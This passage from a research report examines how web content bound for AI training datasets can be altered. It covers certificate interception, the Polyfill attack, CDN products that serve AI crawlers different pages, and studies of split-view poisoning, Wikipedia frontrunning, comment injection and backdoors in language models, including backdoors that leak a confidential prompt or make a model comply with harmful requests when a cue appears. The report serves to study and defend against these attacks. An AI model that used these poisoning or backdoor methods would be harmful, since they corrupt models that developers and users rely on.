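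The authorities switched the system off on 7 August, after 21 days of intermittent use, and Firefox and Chrome then blocked the certificate even for users who had chosen to trust it. The block covered only that certificate. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, a study by the Open Observatory of Network Interference and two partner organisations, reports further interception under four different root certificates, based on measurements from 2021 to 2024. It affected at least 14 domains on at least 19 networks. A device that has none of these certificates installed will reject the intercepted connection if it checks the certificate.

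### Polyfill: a host under new ownership

All of the protections described so far assume that the website, or the company serving its files, is honest, which was not true in the Polyfill case. Polyfill is a JavaScript library that lets old browsers run newer websites. On more than 100,000 sites, visitors' browsers loaded it from a single address, cdn.polyfill.io, rather than from the site's own copy. In February 2024 a Chinese company bought that domain and the project's GitHub account. SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Hits Over 100k Websites* identifies the buyer as Funnull, a CDN company.

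The address then began to serve malicious code. Sansec, a company that protects online shops, made this public in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) on 25 June, about four months after the sale. The sample it had decoded sent phone users to a sports betting site. The code ran only on certain devices and at certain hours, stayed inactive if the visitor seemed to be a site's administrator, and delayed running if it found visitor-statistics software on the page. People had complained on the project's GitHub page, but their complaints quickly disappeared.

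Comparing copies of the script would have been little use. Willison (2024), a software developer, explains that the service had always tailored its output to each visitor's browser because older browsers need more help. Two people who received different scripts therefore had no reason to be suspicious. For the same reason, a site owner could not publish one hash that every correct copy would match.

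The operator may have been active on other services for much longer. Three days after its first report, Sansec linked the same actor to several other script-hosting domains and dated the malware to at least June 2023. ITPro reported that researchers had traced Polyfill and three similar services, BootCDN, Bootcss and Staticfile, to a single operator using a configuration file that someone had accidentally uploaded.

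HTTPS and Certificate Transparency offered no defence, because the new owner controlled the domain and could obtain valid certificates for it. Other infrastructure companies provided the remedies. Within two days of Sansec's report, Cloudflare was replacing the address with that of its own safe copy in pages as they passed through its network. The registrar Namecheap then put the domain on hold. Cloudflare's fix was welcome, but it also meant that a CDN was rewriting other people's pages on a large scale and at short notice.

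The underlying weakness has not been fixed. Domains often change hands, and a page that refers to an address still relies on whoever owns the domain. Index-type datasets depend on addresses in the same way.

### What a crawler would have noticed

One automated system did receive altered content in bulk. Google's Safe Browsing service loads millions of pages a day in browsers on virtual machines to look for malicious code. When Provos examined its data for March and April 2015, he found that it had received the Great Cannon's injected content from 3 March, 13 days before GreatFire noticed the attack. The data covered eight of Baidu's domains and 19 variants of the replacement script. It also showed an initial test phase that could not have appeared in the victims' own logs. Provos concluded that such attacks are hard to hide from later analysis.

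This is encouraging for archives such as Common Crawl's, which also keep complete responses. However, Safe Browsing is designed to find malicious scripts, and it runs the pages it visits to check what they do. A crawler that only collects text does not run pages, so it would not have joined the attack on GitHub or ended up on a betting site, and the software that extracts plain text would have discarded the scripts. These attacks would therefore have done little to a text dataset, but the crawler's operator would also have had no reason to investigate them.

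When attackers used untrusted certificates to intercept Facebook in Syria in 2011 and GitHub in China in 2013, browsers displayed warnings that users could report. A crawler has no user to see such a warning. Depending on its configuration, it either drops the page, leaving a small gap in the dataset, or ignores the error and stores whatever it receives. If it ignores the error, TLS no longer protects the page from tampering by a carrier. Browsers such as Chrome also require certificates to be publicly logged. A crawler without this requirement would accept an unlogged certificate from a trusted authority.

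Most of the attacks and insertions also had visible effects, such as advertisements on a page, a flood of requests, or phones opening the wrong site. If a carrier or host had changed 1887 to 1878 on the history society's page, browsers and crawlers would have behaved as usual, and only someone who knew when the bridge opened could have noticed the error.

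## Do infrastructure companies already give AI crawlers different content?

Yes, several commercial products that run on CDNs send AI crawlers different content from what human readers get. The site owner normally turns the product on, and the companies advertise what the products do, so they are not evidence of poisoning. They do show that a CDN can recognise a crawler and send it different content without any change to the origin server.

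Researchers use the term "cloaking" for a site showing machines and people different content. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compares what AI agents and people receive from the same sites, and sorts the differences into reduction (the agent gets only part of the page), substitution (it gets a different page) and augmentation (it gets the page plus extra text). CDN products now do all three.

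### Decoy pages for suspected scrapers

In early 2025, AI crawlers sent Cloudflare's network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all requests it received, according to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). Some of these crawlers ignore robots.txt, a file in which a site owner states which pages crawlers may collect. Cloudflare can block them, but it found that blocking alerts the crawler's operator, who then changes methods. In March 2025, it announced AI Labyrinth, which wastes these crawlers' time instead of blocking them.

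Cloudflare used an open-source AI model to choose a range of topics and write pages about them in advance. When it suspects that a visitor to a participating site is an AI scraper, it adds links to these decoy pages to the HTML it delivers. Browsers don't display the links, so people don't follow them, but a program reading the HTML may. Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four links deep into these pages, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot. It then uses what it learns to recognise that bot on other customers' sites.

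Cloudflare describes several safeguards:

- Site owners must opt in.
- Ordinary visitors and verified crawlers, which Cloudflare has checked and listed, don't receive the links.
- The links carry a "nofollow" tag, so crawlers that respect no-crawl instructions should ignore them, as Cloudflare explains in its documentation.
- The decoy text concerns real scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site, because Cloudflare does not want to spread misinformation.

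The press doubted the last of these. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* quotes an Ars Technica report that calls it "unproven" whether the approach prevents misinformation. Hackaday's *Cloudflare’s AI Labyrinth Wants Bad Bots To Get Endlessly Lost* (2025) calls it plausible that the decoy text will end up in training data. Language models make factual errors, and Cloudflare's announcement does not explain how the company checks the model's text.

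Accurate decoys would still leave a false record of where the text came from. If the history society turned on AI Labyrinth, a scraper might store a page about cell biology under the society's address. Anyone who later judged the text by its source would attribute it to the society, which had never seen it.

The decoys can also reach developers who haven't ignored any site owner's wishes, since a dataset they obtain from someone else's scraper may contain them. Cloudflare also decides which crawlers count as verified. Since July 2026 it has asked operators to show that their bots identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. A new university crawler might meet both conditions but not yet be on the list of verified crawlers, and the nofollow tag would then be its protection against the decoys.

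### Pages rewritten as Markdown

Markdown is a plain-text format that marks a heading with a "#", where HTML needs a pair of tags and often some styling code. The shorter format matters to AI companies because their models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each token takes computing time. When Cloudflare announced Markdown for Agents in February 2026, it reported that the announcement took 16,180 tokens in HTML and 3,150 in Markdown, about 80% fewer.

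If a site owner has turned the feature on, the conversion works as follows:

1. The client requests a page and states in the request's "Accept" header that it would like Markdown.
2. Cloudflare fetches the HTML from the origin.
3. It removes the page's header, footer, navigation, scripts and styling, and converts the rest to Markdown. If the HTML contains a title and description for machines to read, Cloudflare puts them at the top.
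4. It sends the result, labelled as Markdown, and tells caches to store it separately from the HTML version.

The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode were already requesting Markdown in February. A training crawler that doesn't request it gets the usual HTML.

This is an unusually open way of changing a page, because the client has to ask for it. However, it moves text extraction from the developer to the CDN. Developers normally extract the text themselves and can go back to the stored HTML if something is missing. If the history society had printed a correction to the bridge's date in its page footer, the Markdown version would lack it, and a crawler that had saved only that version would have no HTML to check. According to Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents*, the converted page also loses its "ETag" and "Last-Modified" headers, which identify the version of the original page and the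 date of its last change. These headers would be wrong for the converted page, but without them a crawler has less to compare.

Search specialists were more worried about site owners than about Cloudflare. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* reports consultant David McSweeney's warning that Cloudflare forwards the client's "Accept" header to the origin. A dishonest site owner could use the header to tell that a request probably comes from an AI agent and return a special page, which Cloudflare would convert to Markdown and deliver. McSweeney feared a "shadow web" of altered product data and hidden instructions that only machines would see. Site owners could already do this, since many AI crawlers identify themselves when they request a page, but the feature makes it easier.

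Jono Alderson, another consultant, objected to machine-only versions in general. Once a second version of a page exists, AI companies must decide whether to trust it, compare it with the first or ignore it. Microsoft's Fabrice Canel had already said that if publishers made separate pages for language models, Microsoft would crawl both versions anyway to check that they were similar. The same comparison could expose a CDN that altered only one version, but not one that made the same change to both.

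### Redirects and extra text for AI crawlers

Cloudflare also has a product specifically for training crawlers, which redirects them to canonical content. The company keeps the manuals for old versions of its programming tool Wrangler online, with a banner and machine-readable tags that mark them as outdated. Training crawlers do not reliably follow those tags, according to Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training enforces canonical content* (2026). A model that learns from the old manuals may give programmers commands that no longer work.

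Cloudflare's *Introducing Redirects for AI Training* (2026) describes a feature meant to keep AI training crawlers from collecting outdated pages. Site owners can already put a "canonical" tag in a page to name its preferred version. If the owner turns the feature on, Cloudflare redirects verified training crawlers from the outdated page to the preferred one, while people, search crawlers and AI search agents still see the page they requested. This probably makes the training data more accurate. It also shows that a CDN can distinguish crawlers that collect training data from those that collect for search, and send them different text.

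The software company Adobe sells a service that changes the text itself and runs on other companies' CDNs. Adobe's *Optimize at Edge* says the service makes pages "AI friendly" at the CDN without affecting the site's publishing system, human visitors or search bots. The changes include summaries, lists of questions and answers, and simplified text, according to Adobe's *Building a GEO practice for the AI-driven web*. ("GEO", or "generative engine optimisation", means trying to make AI systems mention a brand more often or more favourably.) Customers can preview, edit and withdraw each change.

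Adobe's *Akamai (BYOCDN)* describes how to set up Akamai's network to send requests from a list of AI bots to Adobe's service. The list includes GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which Cloudflare says collect training data. Adobe's *AEM Cloud Service Managed CDN (Fastly)* describes a similar setup on Fastly's network. Both networks can therefore treat AI crawlers differently, although the product is Adobe's. The product also makes Adobe one of the companies that handle the page before it reaches the crawler.

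Of these products, Adobe's comes closest to an attempt to influence what a model learns. A furniture company could use it to publish questions and answers about its sofas that only AI systems read. The answers might be accurate, but if they weren't, no customer would be able to notice and complain.

### Controls over search, agent and training bots

A CDN can also refuse to deliver a page. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), published on 1 July, gave all customers separate controls for three kinds of bot:

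- **Search** bots collect pages in order to answer questions about them later.
- **Agent** bots act for a person in real time, for instance by opening a page that a chatbot's user has asked about.
- **Training** bots collect material for training or fine-tuning a model.

The owner could allow each kind of bot, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare's software detects which pages have advertisements, according to the company's *Block AI Bots*.

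Some crawlers, including Googlebot, collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare planned to apply the strictest relevant rule to these crawlers from 15 September. Owners who blocked training would therefore also have blocked Googlebot and risked losing their sites' place in Google's search results. For new domains, Cloudflare would also have blocked training and agent bots by default on pages with advertisements.

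Cloudflare revised this plan in August. *Say it once*, a post by Lee on the company's blog, introduced a "Disallow" setting for training, which puts a "no training" instruction in the site's robots.txt. Crawlers used for both search and training may still collect the page for search if their operators meet four conditions. They must respect the instruction, let owners opt out of AI summaries, show which addresses were available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's search results. New customers now start without any blocks, except those who say they earn money from advertisements, who start with training disallowed.

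On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google and Apple honoured the opt-outs, but that Microsoft Bing's support for the robots.txt instruction was still pending.

Lee's post also introduced Bot Preference Sync, which writes the robots.txt file from the owner's dashboard settings. Previously the two could conflict, for example when robots.txt disallowed a crawler that the CDN let in. Lee says some crawlers treat such a mismatch as a reason to ignore the owner's preferences. If the site already has a robots.txt file, Cloudflare adds its own lines above the existing ones; otherwise it creates the file.

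The sync is on by default for new customers. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, notes that the sync's three settings do not allow a separate policy for each crawler. This matters to a publisher that has licensed its articles to one AI company and wants to refuse the others. Lee acknowledges the problem and advises such customers to turn off the sync and write their own robots.txt file.

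Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. But according to Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting*, if a site owner has the sync on and disallows training, Cloudflare also blocks training crawlers at the CDN, except those that also serve search. A crawler that only collects training data therefore can't get around the instruction by ignoring it, unless it conceals what it is.

### How blocking changes a corpus

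Missing pages can change a corpus, the body of text on which a model trains, even if every page in it is genuine. The example robots.txt file in Cloudflare's documentation disallows all crawling by CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Since Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in the main open corpora, a site that excludes CCBot will be missing from most of them. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt to refuse the use of their content for training.

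If refusals were spread evenly over the web, the corpus would be smaller but otherwise similar. They probably aren't, because Cloudflare's settings give sites that carry advertising a particular reason to refuse. Let *s* be the share of web pages that come from such sites, *r* the fraction of those pages that a crawler can't collect, and *q* the fraction of all other pages that it can't collect. The advertising-funded share of the corpus is then

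*s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)].

Suppose that 40% of pages come from sites with advertising, and that half of these pages are withheld from training, compared with a tenth of other pages. The advertising sites' share of the corpus then falls from 40% to 0.20 / 0.74, or about 27%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is not in doubt. Many newspapers and magazines depend on advertising, so their reporting would become scarcer in the corpus relative to pages from company websites and shops, whose owners often want AI systems to have information about their products.

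Omission can also change which claims a model is trained on. If the history society refuses to let its pages be used for training, but a travel blog that wrongly dates the bridge to 1878 does not refuse, the corpus contains only the wrong year. No one has altered any content, and both site owners have acted within their rights.

A CDN could produce the same gap by blocking a crawler from pages that the site owner wanted it to collect. The developer would see a refusal like millions of others. Hashes and signatures would not help, because they can only verify pages that arrive. The site owner is more likely to notice, but only if the crawler's operator publishes a list of the addresses where it was refused. The history society could then compare that list with its own settings.

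### Consent and disclosure

The changes all these products make would be tampering without the site owner's permission. Owners are entitled to decide what their sites send to whom, so an approved decoy page does not breach the integrity of the owner's data. But the content can still be inaccurate, and the crawler's copy can still differ from the page people read, which is usually the page a developer wants.

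Permission is also weaker where it rests on a default. If a domain on Cloudflare's free plan has no robots.txt and the owner has not turned on the managed version, Cloudflare serves one that explains how to interpret signals about the use of content. The file includes a statement about rights under European copyright law but sets no preference for that site. With Markdown for Agents, Cloudflare adds a header that permits AI training unless the origin sends its own. According to Cloudflare's documentation, this default does not depend on robots.txt, so a site whose robots.txt refuses training could still send out Markdown pages that allow it. An owner might agree to the conversion without realising that it also permitted training.

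The cases differ more in how much the crawler's operator knows. An operator that requests Markdown knows it will get a converted page, and one that is blocked knows it has been refused. If Cloudflare redirects a training crawler, the operator can see the redirect but can't see that a reader who requests the same address gets the old page. With AI Labyrinth, Cloudflare wants to thwart scrapers "without letting them know".

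To tell an authorised change from an unauthorised one, a developer would first need to know that the CDN had made a change. Some products already provide part of this information. Cloudflare marks the beginning and end of the lines it adds to robots.txt, so anyone can separate them from the owner's. Adobe tells customers testing its service on Fastly to look for a particular response header, and a crawler could look for it too. Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training* explains that a redirect's destination appears in the site's request logs, which helps the owner but not the crawler's operator, who can't read them.

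A fuller notice would include the kind of change the CDN made, who ordered it, and the hash of the original page. A hostile CDN could still omit the notice or claim permission it didn't have, so proof of permission has to come from the site owner, for instance as a signature that the CDN can't forge.

Notices would still be useful without such proof. If honest CDNs labelled every change they made to a page's text, an unlabelled difference between two copies of the page would be a reason to investigate.

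AI Labyrinth can't carry such a label, because scrapers would detect it and leave. But Cloudflare writes the decoy pages in advance and stores them, so it could publish their hashes once it stopped using them. Developers could then find and remove exact copies in their datasets.

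## What has been shown about getting altered content into web-scale datasets?

The CDN products change pages with the site owner's permission. Research on unauthorised changes shows that outsiders, such as people who buy a lapsed domain, edit Wikipedia or leave comments under articles, could get altered content into widely used datasets. However, the researchers mostly measured the opportunities for such changes or simulated them, and none tested changes made by an infrastructure operator.

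The founding study is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which Carlini and colleagues released in 2023 and revised for a security conference in 2024. Earlier papers had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. This one examined whether an attacker could actually do so, without guessing which pages a crawler would collect. The two methods it considered were split-view poisoning, which affects index-type datasets, and frontrunning, which affects snapshots.

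### Split-view poisoning

Split-view poisoning relies on content changing after a dataset's maintainer has indexed it. For example, suppose an image dataset lists the web address of a history society's photograph of a bridge. If the society forgot to renew its domain name, anyone could register the name and put a different picture at that address.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 to find out how many had lapsed. Older datasets had more lapsed domains. Such domains hosted 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrities' faces. COYO-700M was exposed even when new, because it took nearly a year to collect and some of its domains lapsed during that time. On the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

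The study's best-known result is that, at July 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for a year. Earlier experiments had changed models' behaviour by altering about the same share of their training data.

An altered picture matters only if people still download the dataset. The researchers therefore bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month. To exclude ordinary crawlers, they counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it passed two tests:

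- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on the purchased domains, including at least one on each of the six.
- At least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for that dataset.

For CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, these tests cut the number of IP addresses from 2,401 to 64 a month. Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, since the tests miss downloads spread over several IP addresses. The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the total is more reliable than any monthly rate calculated from it.

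The researchers' servers answered every image request with a "not found" error. Download tools skip an image when they get this error, so the researchers did not poison any data.

The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first released the paper. The reviewers were right that the weakness was not new in principle, but the reply matters more to anyone using these datasets. Six of the datasets now include image hashes, which protect users who check them.

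The study's percentages depend on how many domains had lapsed and what they cost, so they can't be used to estimate how much of a dataset a host or CDN could alter.

### Frontrunning

Frontrunning relies on a snapshot capturing a change before it is reverted. Wikipedia asks people who want its text in bulk to download official snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Suppose someone changes a bridge's opening date on Wikipedia from 1887 to 1878, and a volunteer corrects it ten minutes later. If the snapshot process copies the article during those ten minutes, that snapshot will still contain 1878 after the correction.

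Carlini and colleagues estimated how often a deliberate edit could succeed in this way. Using public records, they could usually predict to within about half an hour when a snapshot would reach a given article. They also found that about 32% of the bad edits made from January 2021 to June 2022 had lasted more than an hour before someone reverted them. From these two findings, they estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

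The researchers calculated this figure from records because they considered it unethical to make test edits. It could be too high because the calculation ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocks on abusive accounts and addresses, and because the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. They also made assumptions that could lower it, allowing only one attempt per article and using cautious bounds for the snapshot times. They identified reversions from words in editors' comments, although none of the researchers was an active contributor to Wikipedia in any language.

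Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia that the researchers examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. The researchers doubt that anyone would reach the highest rates in practice, because of blocks and editing limits, but they note that multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

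The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia would depend on the training corpus. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained on the Dolma 3 dataset, shows that Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.067% of that dataset's documents.

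### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues criticised earlier work for concentrating on such small sources and for not following altered text through the developer's filters. In July 2026, they published a study of whether public comments, which outsiders can add to many kinds of pages, end up in training data. For example, a visitor to the history society's site might write under an article that the bridge opened in 1878.

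They broke the probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor applies only to pages where an outsider can add text, and the third only to pages where that text was also captured.

| Factor | What it measures | Value | Who controls this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
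| Injectable | Whether a crawled page has comments | 0.034 | The site owner |
| Captured | Whether an added comment remains after crawling and text extraction | 0.719 | The crawler's operator and the developer |
| Not filtered | Whether the resulting document passes the filters | 0.055 | The developer |

For the first factor, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced comments in stored copies of these pages with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3. The third factor is the survival rate through Dolma 3's filters. The added text made little difference to this rate, which was 7.2% for pages with their original comments.

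Multiplying the factors gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 would have comments. If an outsider commented on all of them, 2,445 would still contain the added text after extraction, and 134 of those would pass the filters.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. However, their figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents that remain afterwards. According to *Olmo 3*, filtering and deduplication reduced the 252.6 billion documents crawled for Dolma 3 to 9.7 billion. The surviving comments would therefore make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus, and the comparison understates their reach.

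The first factor probably has the opposite error, because it treats every page with comments as open to outsiders. In a separate count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let people post without creating an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03% of crawled pages. An account is often easy to create, so the lower figure may be too low. But many sites also block or delete automated posts, and a stored copy of a page doesn't show these protections.

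The estimate can't be adapted to an infrastructure operator. One of its factors is whether strangers can comment on a page, which doesn't affect what the page's host or CDN can change. The other two factors come from short comments on otherwise unchanged pages, and both could be quite different for other changes.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of altered text. A claim that one company was better than another remained in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, but random characters remained in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes most gibberish but often keeps plausible falsehoods, because the model is used to improve the wording, not to check the facts.

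### Advertisements that did not get through

Automated advertising, by contrast, fails as a route into training data because Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's HTML without running the scripts that load the advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a script fills when a visitor's browser opens the page.

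The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame, which is a separate page inside the main one, so the advertisement's text did not become part of the main page. Another 5.6% contained text in the main page itself, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

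*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found the same effect on websites linked to a Chinese influence operation. The websites used scripts to load their articles, and the archived copies that the auditors checked contained no article text.

### Live pages and other filters

Graf and colleagues simulated their comments to avoid harming real sites and tested only Dolma 3's filters. A later paper, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses these limitations by following the output of tools that opponents of AI had already put online. Some were "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, much as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth does. Another was a service that produces normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors.

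The researchers started from eight public addresses that Reddit users had said were serving such material. Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from one tarpit, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from the service that inserts errors. The other five contributed nothing, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because it loaded its text by script.

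Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb to see whether any of this material had reached a finished corpus. FineWeb covers crawls up to June 2025, so only the first tarpit's pages were old enough to be in it. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 of that tarpit's pages. One of those pages appeared in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched the Common Crawl capture to the second.

One page among more than 443 million documents is negligible, but it helps validate the simulations. When the researchers ran the tarpit's archived pages through their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed. At that rate, about one page out of 36 would pass, which is what they found.

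They also compared three sets of filters. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived:

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the service that inserts errors | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Archived pages from the first tarpit | 6.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

C4's filters kept half of the service's text, while DCLM's kept almost none. The survival rate under one set of filters therefore does not reliably predict the rate under another, and the 5.5% that Graf and colleagues measured may not hold outside Dolma 3. The first row exceeds the last under C4 and FineWeb mainly because these filters select English, and only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English.

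None of the filters removed text for being wrong. Three annotators checked 158 of the service's text documents and found at least one error in 69.6%. The service's code passed filters even more often than its text. It passed the filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code. However, this test was a simulation, because StarCoder2's makers take code from public repositories, not web pages.

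The tools' developers ran all three servers whose output Common Crawl had stored, so they were publishing their own material, not altering another site's pages on the way to the crawler. Results could differ for changes made by an infrastructure operator, and neither study tested commercial developers' private crawlers and filters.

### Datasets that have changed since

The figures for split-view poisoning and frontrunning describe datasets as they were in 2022 and 2023. More domains have probably lapsed since then, but users who check the new hashes can reject altered images. In January 2026, Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, stopped making mid-month snapshots of Wikipedia and introduced a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. Wikimedia deprecated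 some of the old files but kept the widely used file of current articles.

The 6.5% estimate depends on the timing of the 2022 process, so it needs recalculating before anyone applies it to the new process. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that the new process also publishes a hash for each file. With the hash, users can check that a downloaded file matches Wikimedia's, but the hash would still match if the snapshot contained a bad edit.

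Old snapshots can also stay in use for years. Dolma 3 came out in 2025, but its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 or earlier. Editing Wikipedia today can't change that text. However, if the March 2023 snapshot included a false edit, Dolma 3 may still contain it, even if a volunteer quickly corrected the live article.

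## How much altered data does it take to change a model?

Experiments show that the millions or billions of other documents in a web-scale corpus dilute the effect of some kinds of altered page but not others. The researchers put the altered documents straight into the training data, so their figures are for documents that a model trained on, not for pages changed on the web, many of which a developer's filters would remove.

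### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every combination three times.

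The documents were meant to install a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish when a cue was present. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the cue raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model. With 250 documents, the cue raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the backdoor did not work with 100 documents.

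The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest models' standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest models'. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest models, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller.

Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and this made little difference either. The dilution itself therefore seems to have been weak, rather than offset by larger models learning more from each example. This is probably because ordinary documents don't contain the cue, so they never teach the model to respond to it normally.

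Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German on a cue. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

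### Why the count matters more than the share

Suppose a training set has *T* tokens, of which *n* poisoned documents with an average length of ℓ tokens make up the share

*f* = *n*ℓ / *T*.

If a backdoor required poisoning a fixed share of the training data, the number of poisoned documents would have to grow in proportion to the dataset. At 0.1%, a rate common in earlier work, the poisoned data would total 12 million tokens for the smallest of these models and 260 million for the largest. Developers could then make poisoning harder by collecting more data.

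If a fixed number *n* is enough, adding more data offers no such protection. It may even increase the risk, because every additional source is another place where altered documents can enter. For this reason, Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models and their datasets grow. It also follows that handling only a small share of the corpus does not make an infrastructure operator harmless, although none of these experiments involved one.

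However, the figure of 250 is specific to the experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the behaviour tested was producing gibberish, and that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models. The result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy, such as when to leak data.

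The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also low for a finished product. The full training run for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, used roughly 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested ratios no higher than 40. They also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

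### What survives later training

The earlier work on that problem is by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They tested four behaviours separately:

- writing gibberish when a cue was present;
- repeating a confidential prompt when a cue was present;
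- complying with harmful requests when a cue was present;
- favouring one product over another, or getting a factual comparison wrong, with no cue at all.

The models then went through two steps of post-training on clean data. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to train it to favour the one people prefer. Three of the four behaviours were still measurable afterwards. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even in models whose training data was only 0.001% poisoned.

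Compliance with harmful requests did not persist. The poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the cue appeared, but they were not measurably less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since they had completed only about 5% of a full OLMo training run. They contrast their result with the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor installed by fine-tuning after pre-training.

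More clean pre-training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly faded. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data, but they drew no general rule from only three cases. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can strengthen its effect.

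To test for bias towards one of two rival companies, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoned data made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each of three pairs of companies, they gave every model 20 comparisons unseen in training and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's version. Models trained without poisoned data did so slightly more than half the time.

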